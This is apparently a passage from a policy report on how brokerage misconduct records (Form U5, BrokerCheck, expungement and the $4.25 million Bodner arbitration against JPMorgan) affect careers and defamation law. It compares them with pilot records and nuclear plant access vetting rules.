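Egan and colleagues found that 48 percent of advisers left their firm in the year after a misconduct entry, compared with 19 percent of other advisers. Some of that gap is due to how the study defined misconduct, because one of the six types of entry it counted is a departure after allegations. But among cases that cost the firm money, advisers were more likely to leave when the payout was larger, which suggests that firms were judging how serious the conduct was.

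Hiring by other firms is a better test of what publishing the record achieves, because an adviser's own firm usually knows what happened whether or not it is published. The penalty in hiring was modest. Of the advisers who left their firms after misconduct, 44 percent had a new job in the industry within a year, compared with 52 percent of those who left without any misconduct. Overall, about 27 percent of advisers with a new misconduct entry were out of the industry a year later, compared with the roughly 9 percent of advisers who leave it in an ordinary year.

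The firms that hired these advisers paid less and already employed more people with similar records. Egan and colleagues suggested that some firms specialize in customers who don't know the records exist or can't interpret them. Misconduct was more common at firms with retail customers, and in counties with older and less educated residents. Egan and colleagues did not regard this pattern as conclusive, but it fits Mafteiu's remark that few investors use the site. If clients don't check the records, a firm loses little by hiring someone whose record would put them off.

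Firms also apply the penalty unevenly. *When Harry Fired Sally* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2022) found that after misconduct women were 20 percent more likely than men to lose their jobs and 30 percent less likely to find new ones. Differences in occupation, productivity, type of misconduct or repeat offending did not account for this. An earlier version of the paper reported that women's misconduct had cost 20 percent less than men's and that women were substantially less likely to reoffend. If firms used records only to estimate risk, they should have treated women more leniently.

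The gap shrank at firms with more female managers, and Egan and colleagues found a similar pattern for men from ethnic minorities. They concluded that managers were more forgiving toward members of their own group. Publishing the same kind of entry about everyone therefore doesn't guarantee that employers will read it the same way.

None of these comparisons can fully separate the effect of the record from the effect of the conduct behind it. Honigsberg and Jacob came closer by using the element of chance in how FINRA arbitrators are chosen. When a broker asks for expungement, a computer draws a random list of arbitrators from the region, and the parties choose from that list. Some arbitrators grant nearly every request and others are stricter, so a broker's chances depend partly on the draw. Brokers who draw lenient lists should otherwise be similar, on average, to those who draw strict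 ones. If their careers then differ, the likely cause is that more of the brokers with lenient lists had their records cleared.

Among brokers whose result depended on which arbitrators were drawn, those who won expungement were 21 percentage points less likely to leave their firm than those who lost, and they stayed registered for longer. This is the best evidence here that the entry itself affects employment. It also suggests that firms object to being publicly associated with an accusation as well as to the conduct, because a broker's current firm will often know about the complaint even after arbitrators delete the entry.

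### Leaving brokerage without leaving finance

Most of this research treated a person who disappeared from FINRA's register as having left the industry. *Regulatory leakage among financial advisors* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2025) checked that assumption by matching BrokerCheck to records of investment advisers and of more than two million licensed insurance sellers. Of the 456,906 people who gave up their FINRA registration between 2012 and 2022 and stayed out, 26.5 percent were registered with another financial regulator. The true share is probably higher, because the insurance data left out anyone who had moved into insurance and since retired. *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2022) had put the share at a little over a third.

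The option of working under another license matters most after serious misconduct, which the 2025 study defined as criminal or regulatory violations, civil judgments and terminations after allegations. Such an entry raised the chance that a broker would leave FINRA's register in the following year by only 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points if the broker had no other registration, but by almost 36 points if the broker was also licensed in insurance. Many of the people the industry seemed to have expelled had therefore given up one license and kept working under another.

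Their new work was often similar to their old work. Among former brokers in insurance, 92 percent could sell annuities, which are investment products that pay out an income, and fewer than 15 percent could sell products such as home insurance. Former brokers with past misconduct continued to have higher rates of misconduct. FINRA barred one man in 2008 after alleging that he had sent clients false account statements to hide their losses. He still held five kinds of Florida insurance license in 2022.

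Honigsberg and colleagues also studied what happened when FINRA tried to push out high-risk brokers. In 2018 FINRA proposed that firms obtain its approval before hiring brokers with a substantial history of misconduct. In 2019 it proposed restrictions on firms that employed unusually many of them, including a requirement that some firms set money aside for customers. It adopted both proposals in 2021, largely as written. The researchers compared brokers who met FINRA's definition with colleagues who did not but had similar qualifications and worked at the same firm, in the same county and year. After FINRA announced the proposals, the targeted brokers became significantly more likely to leave its register, and thousands did. Of those who left, 98 percent were registered to sell insurance when the researchers traced them.

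So FINRA's rules excluded people from brokerage, but mostly moved them to a field with less supervision. Insurance has no national website where consumers can look up a seller's misconduct, and few states make that information available. A former broker's BrokerCheck report normally stays up for ten years, but someone buying an annuity has little reason to look there. A departure record protects clients only if the employer consults it or the clients know to check it themselves.

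### Whether the records change behavior

Deterrence is the hardest effect to establish. Every broker in these studies worked under a system of public records, so the studies can't show how those brokers would have behaved without one. High rates of repeat misconduct show that the records failed to deter some people, but not how many others behaved better because of them.

The random lists of arbitrators allow an indirect test of whether a bad record restrains brokers. If it does, removing it should lead to more misconduct. Honigsberg and Jacob found that brokers who won expungement because of a lenient draw later had, on average, 0.31 more years containing an allegation or another expunged entry than those who lost. One possible reason is that FINRA punishes repeat offenders more severely, and a broker with a cleared record starts again from the lowest penalty. Winning may also make brokers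 overconfident, and those who win stay in the industry longer, which gives them more time to offend. Honigsberg and Jacob's further tests suggested that longer careers contributed but were not the main cause.

Most of the increase, however, came from further successful expungements. Brokers who had won once applied more often and won more often. They may have been treating clients worse, or they may have learned that the procedure works and used it against complaints they would otherwise have left alone. Even if their conduct did get worse, the study could not separate the effect of losing public exposure from the effect of losing the regulator's file, because expungement deletes both. The result is consistent with deterrence, but the evidence for deterrence is much weaker than the evidence for prediction.

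Honigsberg and Jacob also telephoned 554 brokers to ask why more of them didn't seek expungement. Only 19 agreed to talk, too few to represent the profession. Many thought that the process cost too much, with most estimates between $25,000 and $50,000, or that they would probably lose. Some hadn't known that the public could see allegations against them, so publication couldn't have deterred them.

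## The $4.25 million award against JPMorgan and the law on false termination notices

Brokers who believe a Form U5 is false can post a comment beside it, and they can also bring a claim in FINRA's arbitration forum, where private arbitrators take the place of a judge and jury. The arbitrators can recommend changes to the record and order the firm to pay damages. In May 2026 a panel in Los Angeles did both for Brent Bodner, whom JPMorgan had dismissed over a $642.50 platter of deli food. It awarded him $4.25 million, and JPMorgan has asked a federal court to cancel the award.

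JPMorgan says New York law governed the case, and New York gives firms absolute privilege for what they write on Form U5. The arbitrators ruled for Bodner anyway and gave no reasons. A firm's protection therefore depends on who hears the claim as well as which state's law applies.

### The dismissal

Bodner had worked for JPMorgan Chase Bank since 2006 and managed about $1 billion for its clients. He usually gave a Super Bowl party for friends and relatives. For the February 2024 game, he invited clients and prospective clients instead, according to his lawyer, Marc Rosen. InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan contests $4.25M order over LA advisor's Super Bowl spending* (2026) reports that only one couple came: his cousin, who was a client, and her boyfriend, a wealthy businessman whom Bodner hoped to sign up. A bank colleague also came. Bodner had paid for the food with his corporate card.

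Bodner's assistant, who is also his sister, filed the expense report and gave the deli as the location of the meal, although the deli had delivered the food to his home. Both sides accept that the location was wrong. The bank's investigators concluded that Bodner had obtained approval for a client dinner at the deli and then held a party at home for family and friends. Rosen replied that it was a business meeting and that the cost was below the bank's limit per person, even with only four people present. He also said the assistant had testified to filing similar expenses the same way for more than a decade.

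The bank dismissed Bodner on May 29, 2024. The bank isn't a FINRA member, but Bodner was registered through its affiliate, J.P. Morgan Securities, so that brokerage had to file a Form U5. The brokerage filed it on June 24, four days before the deadline, and amended it the next day. According to J.P. Morgan Securities' *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award* (2026), the form stated that the bank had dismissed Bodner for violating its business hospitality policy regarding the purpose and location of an entertainment event.

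That description is more specific than "violated firm policy", the kind of entry FINRA rejects. But as paraphrased in the petition, it omits the amount of money and the assistant's part in the error. A manager at another firm could reasonably take it to mean that Bodner had lied to get the bank to pay for a party, which the bank believed and Bodner denied.

### The award

In November 2024 Bodner brought claims against the brokerage, alleging that the Form U5 defamed him, that his dismissal was wrongful, and that the firm had wrongfully damaged his business relationships (tortious interference). He asked for $15 million in compensation and another $15 million in punitive damages.

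The three arbitrators held hearings on six days in March and April 2026 and issued their award on May 21. They gave Bodner $4.25 million in compensatory damages and rejected punitive damages. They also added 10 percent annual interest until the firm pays, so each year of further litigation could cost JPMorgan about $425,000. The arbitrators didn't say in the award which of the three claims succeeded or how they arrived at the sum. J.P. Morgan Securities says that none of the damages calculations from Bodner's own expert came close to $4.25 million.

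The panel also recommended changing the reason for leaving to "voluntary" and deleting the explanation. Whether or not the dismissal was justified, this would make the record less accurate, because Bodner did not choose to leave and neither side claims he did. The panel could have kept "discharged" and replaced the explanation with facts both sides accept, for example that an expense report listed a deli as the location of a meal served at his home. Other brokerages could then have judged the matter for themselves.

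The change would matter mainly to regulators and future employers, because BrokerCheck doesn't publish a broker's reason for leaving a firm. The old entry did not keep Bodner out of the industry. He is now a managing director at Wells Fargo, although his position there doesn't show how many clients he lost.

### JPMorgan's case for overturning it

J.P. Morgan Securities filed its petition in the federal court for the Central District of California on June 18, 2026. It filed the full motion to vacate the award on June 29, the latest reported step, according to Law360's *JPMorgan Fights $4M Arbitration Loss Over Super Bowl Firing* and PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Pushes for Reform Following $4 Million Deli Meat Verdict*.

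Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a federal court can cancel an arbitration award if the arbitrators "exceeded their powers", but not just because they made a mistake. As the petition explains, the federal appeals court that covers California reads this to include awards that are "completely irrational" or that show "manifest disregard" for the law. Manifest disregard requires that the arbitrators recognized the applicable law and then ignored it.

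J.P. Morgan Securities argues that the panel did this on all three claims:

- **Defamation.** Bodner's employment contract called for New York law, which gives Form U5 absolute privilege. The firm says that it told the arbitrators this in its written answer and in its opening and closing statements, and that Bodner never disputed it.
- **Wrongful termination.** New York doesn't let an at-will employee, whom an employer may dismiss for any reason, sue for wrongful termination. In any case the bank had employed Bodner, and he had brought his claim against the brokerage.
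- **Tortious interference.** The claim requires a business relationship with someone else. Bodner's contract said that the clients belonged to the bank, and the firm says that he conceded this. He also testified that he had no plans to leave, so he could not have expected to serve those clients anywhere else.

The firm separately objects to the new entry on the Form U5. FINRA requires these forms to be accurate, and the firm argues that the arbitrators had no basis for ordering a false one.

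J.P. Morgan Securities' most ambitious argument is constitutional. Brokerages must belong to FINRA, which requires them to arbitrate disputes with their brokers, so the firm says it was "compelled to litigate in FINRA's lawless forum." It argues that due process therefore entitles it to a fuller review, in which a judge would decide the legal questions afresh and check whether substantial evidence supported the factual findings. To succeed, it must persuade the court that this private forum is close enough to government for the Constitution to apply.

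Brokers can't choose the forum either, because FINRA requires them to sign a Form U4 before they can work in the industry, and the form commits them to arbitration. The securities lawyer Bill Singer made a similar complaint on their behalf in BrokeAndBroker's *JP Morgan Securities Ordered to Pay $1.4 Million in Damages* (2023). He wrote that FINRA forces employees into an industry-sponsored forum that seldom explains its awards, and that large firms like it that way.

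### Why the missing reasons help Bodner

Singer was writing about a case in which the same brokerage had made the same privilege argument and lost. In 2017 the firm filed a Form U5 about a broker, Dustin Luckett. He claimed defamation, tortious interference and two other wrongs, and in 2022 arbitrators awarded him $1.4 million without explaining their decision. The firm asked a federal court in Kentucky to cancel the award, arguing among other things that New York's absolute privilege should have applied.

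The judge refused to overturn the award in September 2023. Because the arbitrators had given no reasons, the award had to stand if any one of Luckett's four legal theories could plausibly support it. The judge found that both tortious interference and defamation could. On tortious interference, one witness had testified that Merrill Lynch had set a start date for Luckett but could not approve him once the Form U5 appeared. Another had said that Raymond James would probably have offered him a job if not for the termination. The judge thought the arbitrators could have inferred that J.P. Morgan Securities knew other brokerages would read the form.

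BrokeAndBroker's account of that ruling shows a weakness in any privilege that protects firms only from defamation claims. The same sentence on a Form U5 can support both a defamation claim and a claim for interfering with a job offer. If arbitrators don't say which claim they accepted, a court can uphold the damages without deciding whether the privilege applied.

JPMorgan may have a better case against Bodner. Luckett's interference claim rested on specific job offers, while Bodner's petition for damages concerned lost clients and business. According to JPMorgan's summary of the hearings, Bodner also accepted that New York law applied and conceded that the clients were not his, but his lawyers can point to other testimony. The Kentucky ruling doesn't bind a court in California, but the California court will also have to guess at the panel's reasoning.

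Singer said in Financial Planning's *JPMorgan takes legal longshot fighting $4.25M salami incident arb award* (2026) that the court must uphold the award if any plausible interpretation of the facts supports it. Rosen put JPMorgan's chances close to zero. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but other recent cases have also gone badly for firms. In March 2026 UBS failed to overturn a $1 million award to a broker it had dismissed over questionable trades, and in June a judge rejected UBS's challenge to a $95.3 million award in a customer's case. Bodner is more likely than not to keep the award, even if a court would have dismissed his defamation claim at the start.

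### The same false statement in different states

FINRA uses the same Form U5 nationwide, but state law determines when a broker can recover damages for what a firm writes on it. In New York, the 2007 MetLife decision rules out damages for defamation even if the firm lied.

Other states protect only firms that act in good faith. SIFMA (2026), writing to FINRA for the securities industry, listed at least fifteen states that have adopted a uniform law giving firms qualified immunity for statements that industry rules require on Form U5. Fifteen is well short of the majority of states that SIFMA said follow this standard, although courts elsewhere may reach a similar result by applying the qualified privilege that covers ordinary job references.

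FINRA's predecessor tried to replace this patchwork in 1998 by proposing a national rule for arbitration that would have overridden state law. A broker could have recovered only by proving, with "clear and convincing" evidence, that the firm knew its statement was false in some important respect or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. That is a higher standard of proof than the usual one in civil cases, which is "more likely than not". FINRA says that its predecessor withdrew the proposal in 2005, partly because of what states and courts had done since 1998.

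The table compares how these rules apply to a false entry when the firm lied and when it believed the accusation after a careless but not reckless investigation. The table also includes FINRA's test for removing an entry, which works differently.

| Rule | What the broker has to show | If the firm lied | If the firm was careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's absolute privilege | No proof is enough | No damages for defamation | No damages for defamation |
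| Qualified privilege or immunity | The statement was false and made with malice | Damages possible | Usually no damages |
| FINRA's predecessor's 1998 proposal | Knowing or reckless falsehood, by clear and convincing evidence | Damages possible with strong proof | No damages |
| FINRA's test for removal without a court order | The information is "defamatory in nature" | Removal possible | Removal possible |

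In the example of Moreno, the broker whose client accused him of forgery, qualified privilege would probably protect his former firm if it had believed the client, even if a few more hours of checking would have shown that her husband had signed the form. Moreno would need a remedy that didn't depend on proving bad faith.

### Removing an entry without proving defamation

FINRA removes termination information without a court order if arbitrators recommend expunging it and state that they are doing so because it is defamatory in nature. The arbitrators don't have to find that the broker has proved every element of defamation. If they leave out that statement, the broker must ask a court to confirm the award before FINRA will remove the information.

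Luckett's arbitrators included the phrase, so he only had to send FINRA a copy of the award. Bodner's arbitrators did not include it, so his Form U5 stays as it is until a court confirms his award, which JPMorgan is asking a court to cancel.

A looser test makes sense when the only result is a corrected record. An innocent broker needs the false entry removed whether or not the firm acted maliciously, and removing it does the firm little harm. But FINRA has described this test so loosely that it could cover true statements, such as an accurate report that a broker stole from a client. SIFMA quotes FINRA's 2014 training materials for arbitrators as saying that information is defamatory in nature if it portrays the broker "in a negative light".

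SIFMA also suspects that arbitrators apply the looser test when they award damages. FINRA gives them guidance on expungement, but SIFMA knows of none on what a broker must prove to win money for defamation. As indirect evidence, it points to large and unpredictable awards and argues that so many brokers could not have met the demanding legal standard. Most panels don't explain their decisions, so the awards can't confirm or refute SIFMA's suspicion.

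BrokeAndBroker's *FINRA Arbitration Panel Finds TD Ameritrade Grossly Negligent With Form U5* describes an exception, in which the panel published its reasons. TD Ameritrade had dismissed an employee, Izak, and cited its "core values" on her Form U5 without giving details. The panel could not tell which values she had allegedly violated. It found the firm grossly negligent for the vague wording and for not preparing the form with due care. On that basis it found defamation per se, a category in which the law presumes harm to reputation.

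Vagueness and carelessness are poor substitutes for the usual requirements of a false statement and, where a qualified privilege applies, malice. That supports SIFMA's concern about how arbitrators decide these claims. But TD Ameritrade got into trouble for disclosing too little, which undercuts SIFMA's argument that the firms that disclose the most are most at risk. A firm that responds to Bodner's award by making its explanations vaguer may just face a different kind of claim.

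### What the reported awards can show

Awards over Form U5 statements vary widely. Shustak Reynolds & Partners' *FINRA Panel Awards Over $11 Million to Defamed Former UBS Employee* describes one of the largest, which included $7.5 million in punitive damages. BrokeAndBroker's *FINRA Arbitration Panel Slams Cetera Advisors with $3 Million Defamation Damages* (2022) covers a $3 million award against Cetera Advisors. Financial Planning's *Merrill Lynch ordered to pay $25 over ‘defamatory’ U5 statements* reports that a broker named Ennis won $25, far less than he had spent on a lawyer, but the panel cleared his record.

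These figures can't show what a typical broker receives, because reporters and law firms tend to publicize unusual cases and most disputes settle privately. Of the 5,950 disputes within the industry that FINRA closed from 2021 through 2025, 59 percent settled and 24 percent ended in an award. Those totals also include disputes between two firms or two brokers, and FINRA doesn't say how often brokers win claims over Form U5.

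The possibility of a very large award can still affect what firms write, because a compliance officer describing a dismissal will remember $4.25 million better than $25. The risk is also hard to estimate, because the officer can't learn from unexplained awards which wording would have been safe.

Brokers' lawyers think arbitrators have reasons to favor firms. Both sides help choose the panel, and large firms appear before FINRA arbitrators often, while most brokers do so only once. A lawyer named Gomberg, whose client had won a multimillion-dollar award against UBS, told Financial Planning that the arbitrators in that case were unlikely ever to be chosen again. He said arbitrators know that awarding punitive damages over a Form U5 would end their careers. If he is right, the famous awards are exceptions in a system that usually gives brokers too little. His claim is as hard to test as SIFMA's,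 for the same reason.

### Two brokers who won

In January 2024, arbitrators in FINRA case 22-00681 awarded a claimant more than $500,000 for defamation on a Form U5. Two months later, the claimant settled FINRA disciplinary charges over the same alleged misconduct that the form had described. SIFMA cites the case as an example of how unpredictable these awards have become.

If the misconduct took place as the firm reported it, the award was wrong in every state, because truth is a complete defense to defamation. The settlement doesn't quite prove that the report was accurate, since people settle with regulators for many reasons and a firm can describe real misconduct in a false or exaggerated way. But the firm had reported something FINRA considered serious enough to pursue, and reporting it cost the firm half a million dollars. Judge Pigott, dissenting in the MetLife case, argued that truth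 and a qualified privilege were enough to protect an honest firm, but that depends on the tribunal reliably recognizing the truth.

The opposite worry is retaliation, which Brooke Pilant alleged before she won her expungement against Ameriprise in July 2026. If her account is right, Ameriprise could use a regulatory form to discredit an employee who complained, and the form would have looked to readers like any other compliance disclosure. Only the arbitrators had the power to overrule the firm.

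A broker can also become a target by joining a competitor. Michael Nolan left JPMorgan for RBC Wealth Management in September 2022. Financial Planning's *Ex-JPMorgan advisor's $250K award adds to rising tide of defamation claims* recounts his claim that JPMorgan defamed him by accusing him of sharing private firm information with a client, among other violations. Arbitrators awarded him $250,000 and called for the accusations to be removed.

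Qualified privilege, which lets a broker recover damages only if the firm acted with malice, would probably have protected the firm in case 22-00681, since an accusation that FINRA itself went on to pursue is unlikely to be a deliberate lie. It would still allow damages when a firm deliberately lies about a whistleblower or a departing rival. Absolute privilege would protect the firm in all of these cases, which is a strong reason to prefer qualified privilege, provided that arbitrators apply it.

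### The dispute over reform

On March 2, 2026, FINRA raised these questions in Regulatory Notice 26-06, a broad request for comment on its arbitration system. It asked whether arbitrators should have to find a false statement of fact, bad faith and malice before they award damages over a Form U5. It also asked whether firms should have more immunity, whether arbitrators in these cases need special training or experience, and whether FINRA should keep removing entries without a court order.

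The comment period closed on May 1, three weeks before Bodner's award. By the end of June, according to PYMNTS, large banks were pressing for changes that would protect them from similar cases. Any new rule would need approval from FINRA's board and then the SEC. Changes to Form U5 would also involve state regulators, who use it too.

SIFMA wants three changes to defamation cases. Arbitrators would have to find explicitly that the firm's statement was false and that the firm knew this or recklessly disregarded the truth. FINRA would train arbitrators on those requirements. Firms would get qualified immunity for whatever the rules require them to report, with a safe harbor for firms that choose their answers from a menu instead of writing an explanation.

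The proposal is narrower than New York's rule and would still let a broker recover for a lie. But its definition of malice leaves out spite, which the New York court included when it described qualified privilege. If a manager with a grudge against a broker heard a rumor of misconduct, sincerely believed it and reported it in the most damaging terms he could find, the firm would owe nothing under SIFMA's definition unless the manager had been reckless about the truth.

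Immunity alone would not have saved JPMorgan either, because New York law already gave the firm stronger protection than SIFMA is asking for, and the arbitrators still awarded $4.25 million. The requirement for an explicit finding would help more, because a panel would have to state that the firm had lied or been reckless, and a court could check whether the panel had made that finding. But arbitrators could still award the same amount for tortious interference, as the judge in Luckett's case thought they might have done. To protect honest reports, a rule would have to cover every claim based on the contents of the form.

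Explained decisions would help with all of this, but they are very rare. Arbitrators may give reasons, but must do so only if both sides ask at least 20 days before the first hearing. FINRA counted 40 joint requests from 2009 through 2016. It then dropped the $400 fee and received only 34 more in the nine years through 2025, so cost was evidently not the main obstacle. Each side may prefer an award without reasons because it would be harder to challenge if that side won.

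SIFMA opposes requiring arbitrators to explain their decisions, arguing that this would slow cases down without any proven benefit. That is hard to reconcile with its complaint that nobody can tell which standard arbitrators are using. The specific finding on malice that it requests would explain only a small part of a decision, the part firms most want explained. Brokers who lose would get nothing similar, though they have just as much reason to want to know why.

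SIFMA would also let firms and brokers agree in advance to use a different arbitration forum, and would have industry disputes heard only by arbitrators on FINRA's "non-public" list, who mostly have past or present ties to finance. At present a three-member panel in a broker's case has one such member and two from outside the industry. J.P. Morgan Securities complained that Bodner's panel had "little to no experience in the financial services industry", although one of its three members was on the non-public list. Bodner was accusing one of the industry's largest employers of ruining his reputation, and he could reasonably doubt that a panel drawn entirely from the industry would be impartial, even if its members might understand an expense policy better. Brokers could have similar doubts about a forum chosen by contract, because the firm usually writes the contract.

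FINRA could resolve much of this dispute by setting separate standards for correcting a record and awarding damages. Arbitrators would correct an entry whenever the broker showed that it was false or misleading, even if the firm had acted honestly. They would award damages only if they explicitly found that the firm had made a false statement knowingly or recklessly. Honest firms could then write frankly without risking millions, and a broker in Moreno's position could clear his name. But fewer lawyers would take a case with no prospect of damages, and many brokers already think that expungement costs too much, so FINRA would probably have to offer a cheaper procedure for people who want only a correction.

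### The different bargain for pilots

Congress set a more uniform rule for airlines. Once a pilot has signed the release that airlines may require, the U.S. Code bars lawsuits over the records, including claims of defamation, negligence, invasion of privacy or interference with a contract. It also overrides state laws that would impose liability for supplying or using the records. Airlines therefore don't face the uncertainty that JPMorgan did, where the outcome may depend on the state, how the claim is labeled and who the arbitrators are.

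The statute governing the FAA's Pilot Records Database grants immunity even for most deliberate lies, but in exchange it lets pilots inspect their records. The FAA must provide the records within 30 days of a written request and give the pilot a reasonable opportunity to submit comments correcting any inaccuracies. A pilot can check the records before applying for a job, while a broker may first see a Form U5 when the firm files it. But the statute provides no equivalent of the FINRA panel that ruled on Bodner's entry.

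The two laws also differ in what employers must report. The pilot records cover a person's performance as a pilot, including training, competence and dismissals, and exclude disciplinary actions that were later overturned. Form U5 has no such exclusion, which is why Moreno's "yes" answers remain after the review clears him. Strong immunity does less harm when most of the records describe test results and training that someone else can check. It would be much more dangerous for an entry like Bodner's, where the two sides agree about the sandwiches and the address and dispute only whether he meant to deceive his employer.

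## How nuclear plants rely on each other's vetting

Companies that run nuclear plants mainly tell one another whether they trusted a worker, whereas pilot records and Form U5 describe what the worker did. In the US, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses these companies, which are called licensees. They must vet anyone who will have unescorted access to a plant's protected area, the part of the site behind physical barriers and controlled entrances.

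Much of this workforce is temporary. According to Courthouse News' *Nuclear Plant Loses Access to Background Check Database*, the number of workers at Florida Power & Light's St. Lucie plant can more than double when a reactor shuts down for refueling or maintenance. Many are contractors who soon move on to a shutdown at another company's plant. Federal rules let the second plant use the first plant's vetting, and require it to take into account any decision by the first to deny a worker access.

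The main text is *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* in the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.56). It requires "high assurance" that people with access are trustworthy and reliable and don't pose an unreasonable risk, including a risk of sabotage that would release radiation. The same vetting applies to people who never enter the site but could interfere with its safety or security by computer.

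### Vetting a first-time worker

A licensee can't begin any part of the investigation until the applicant has signed a consent form that also allows his information to be shared. The licensee may refuse access to anyone who won't allow it to be shared with other plants. An applicant can withdraw his consent later, but investigators will finish the checks they have started, and other plants will be able to see that he withdrew.

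The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, turns the rule into detailed procedures in a guideline known as NEI 03-01. The 2014 revision, *Nuclear Power Plant Access Authorization Program*, requires the consent form to state that nobody forced the applicant to sign, though the applicant's only alternative is to look for work elsewhere.

The applicant then fills in a personal history, including any earlier denial of nuclear access. Deliberately leaving something out is a ground for refusal. Investigators confirm his identity, review his full credit history and send his fingerprints for an FBI criminal record check. They also question at least two people about his character, neither close relatives nor members of his household. A psychologist or psychiatrist assesses him, normally with a standard written test, and interviews him if his scores cross preset thresholds.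 Separate NRC fitness-for-duty rules require drug and alcohol tests.

A newcomer's employment check covers the past three years, or the time since he turned 18 if that is shorter. Investigators contact every employer from the most recent year. For the two years before that, they contact the employer he worked for longest in each month. They ask why he left, whether the employer would rehire him and whether anything casts doubt on his trustworthiness.

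For jobs outside the industry, nuclear plants get the same guarded references as everyone else, and an employer can still say as little as Harrow said about Pike. If it doesn't answer within three business days, the investigators record that it didn't respond and confirm the job through another source. That would establish that Pike worked at Harrow, but probably not that Harrow suspected him of theft. Under the guideline, investigators can also accept answers that an employer gives "in accordance with its policy on providing information", as long as the result supports a favorable decision.

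The licensee's reviewing official weighs all of this together. The official may deny access as soon as one disqualifying fact appears, but can't grant it until every check is complete and the results support granting it. The public rule contains no scoring system, and NEI sends some of the criteria to licensees in a restricted supplement, so applicants can't see the whole standard. The official must also corroborate any accusation from an unnamed source before using it to deny someone access.

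Contractors and specialist screening companies often carry out the checks, but only a licensee can grant access. The people who collect and judge the information must also pass vetting.

### Watching people who have access

A background check goes out of date, so another plant could hardly rely on one from years ago without some assurance about the worker's conduct since. The rule provides that assurance through behavioral observation. Everyone with access must pass an exam on recognizing suspicious behavior, take refresher training about once a year and report concerns about coworkers. The guideline's examples of concerning behavior include an unusual interest in security matters outside a person's job and frequent unexplained absences.

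These reports go to the reviewing official, who must suspend or end the person's access during the investigation if there is reason to doubt that person's trustworthiness. Workers must also report their own arrests and criminal charges, and the official must reassess the worker on the day the report arrives. Supervisors review each worker once a year. Each year, plants run at least half as many random drug and alcohol tests as there are people in the testing program.

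Licensees repeat the credit and criminal record checks every five years. For people who could do the most damage, they repeat the checks every three years and add a new psychological assessment every five years. This group includes security managers, network administrators, armed guards, reactor operators and the officials who grant access. If a recheck is late, the licensee must withdraw access until it is done, but this administrative withdrawal doesn't count as a denial.

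Workers who spend more than 30 days in a row outside any approved program lose their access, even if they have done nothing wrong. They must repeat some of the vetting to get it back.

### What plants must tell each other

When the earlier plant's decision was favorable, the next plant may rely on it. Under paragraph (h)(5), it can accept another plant's whole program or one element, such as a psychological assessment. Paragraph (h)(6) lets it use information other plants gathered while the person was applying for access or had it. The new plant must make sure the other program met the federal standard, and its own reviewing official still decides whether to grant access.

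An unfavorable decision has a much stronger effect. Under paragraph (h)(3), a plant may not let anyone into its protected area whom another plant has denied, or whose access ended other than favorably, until it has completed the full vetting for a newcomer. The ban includes escorted visits, which are allowed for people nobody has vetted, and supervised remote work on the plant's sensitive systems. To enforce this, plants should check nearly every visitor against the industry database each day before the visitor first goes in, according to the guideline.

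After a full investigation, the second plant's reviewing official can still decide that the person is now trustworthy. Serious drug and alcohol violations are an exception because they carry bans of five years or life, and the database won't accept a new application during the ban.

If an applicant has signed a release, paragraph (d)(4)(v) of the rule requires the earlier plant to provide the information that another plant requests about a denial or an unfavorable termination. Nuclear plants also have more reason to answer than most former employers do, because they may later need records from the company that is asking.

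Under paragraph (o)(6), a licensee or contractor that discovers damaging information about someone must tell the reviewing official at every plant where that person has access, the same day and without waiting for a request. Each official then decides what to do. The guideline applies this deadline on weekends too. The deadline is much shorter than a brokerage's 30 days because a person who still has access at another plant could use it that night.

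The guideline also requires a reviewing official to examine every dismissal for cause, and every resignation in place of dismissal, and decide whether the conduct makes the person untrustworthy. This keeps the employer's reason for ending a job separate from the plant's judgment about access, so a contractor could dismiss a welder for slow work without making him unfit to enter a plant. If someone leaves before an official has judged damaging information about them, the database shows an "Admin Data" entry naming the company that holds the information.

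Resigning makes matters worse for a nuclear worker who fails a drug test. A first positive result bars him from access for at least 14 days, but if he quits before the plant can act on it, the minimum is five years. A broker under suspicion, by contrast, may well improve his record by resigning early.

### One welder and four gaps

Suppose a contract welder named Dunn finishes a job at the Ashby plant, which ends his access favorably because he no longer needs it. He later applies to Corley, a plant with a different licensee. No approved program covered him in between, and nothing damaging has come to light. The table combines the federal rule with the 2014 guideline to show what Corley must do, based on the number of days between the end of his access and his application.

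| Check | 20 days | 120 days | 500 days | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent, personal history and proof of identity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Past employers | None | Longest job in each month since Ashby | Every job in the past year, then the longest in each month back to Ashby | Every job in the past year, then the longest in each month for two more years |
| Credit history and character references | No | No | Yes | Yes |
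| FBI criminal record check | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Psychological assessment | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Drug and alcohol tests | Only if a random draw selects him | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What may finish after he starts work | Drug test result, if selected | Employer checks and drug test result | Nothing | Nothing |

In every case Dunn's training must be current, and Corley's reviewing official must decide that he is trustworthy.

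After 20 days, Corley accepts nearly all of Ashby's vetting without repeating it. Dunn must still enter a random draw for drug and alcohol testing. His chance of selection must be at least one month's share of the plant's normal testing rate, or about 4 percent if the plant tests at the minimum rate.

After 120 days, Corley can let Dunn in before it has spoken to any of his recent employers. It then has five business days to finish the employment check, or ten if the delay is outside its control and it knows of nothing potentially disqualifying from the past five years. If the check is still unfinished, Corley must withdraw his access. Dunn could therefore spend about two weeks inside the plant before Corley finds out why his last employer let him go.

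The regulation is vague about this gap: licensees must satisfy the general requirements "with consideration of" how long the person has been away. The guideline is clearer. Its list for gaps of 31 to 365 days leaves out the credit, reference, criminal record and psychological checks.

If Dunn left Ashby 500 days ago, Corley has to repeat all of these checks before he enters. Its employment check covers only those 500 days, because Ashby and earlier plants have already covered the years before. Corley would contact every employer Dunn had in the past 365 days and, for the 135 days before that, the one he worked for longest in each month.

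Four years after leaving Ashby, Dunn counts as a newcomer. The employment check for newcomers covers only three years, so nobody has to ask about his first year away. The FBI check would find an arrest from that year, but if an employer had dismissed him for stealing tools and never called the police, Corley might not learn of it. The investigation goes back five years only if it turns up a drug or alcohol problem that no plant has yet reviewed.

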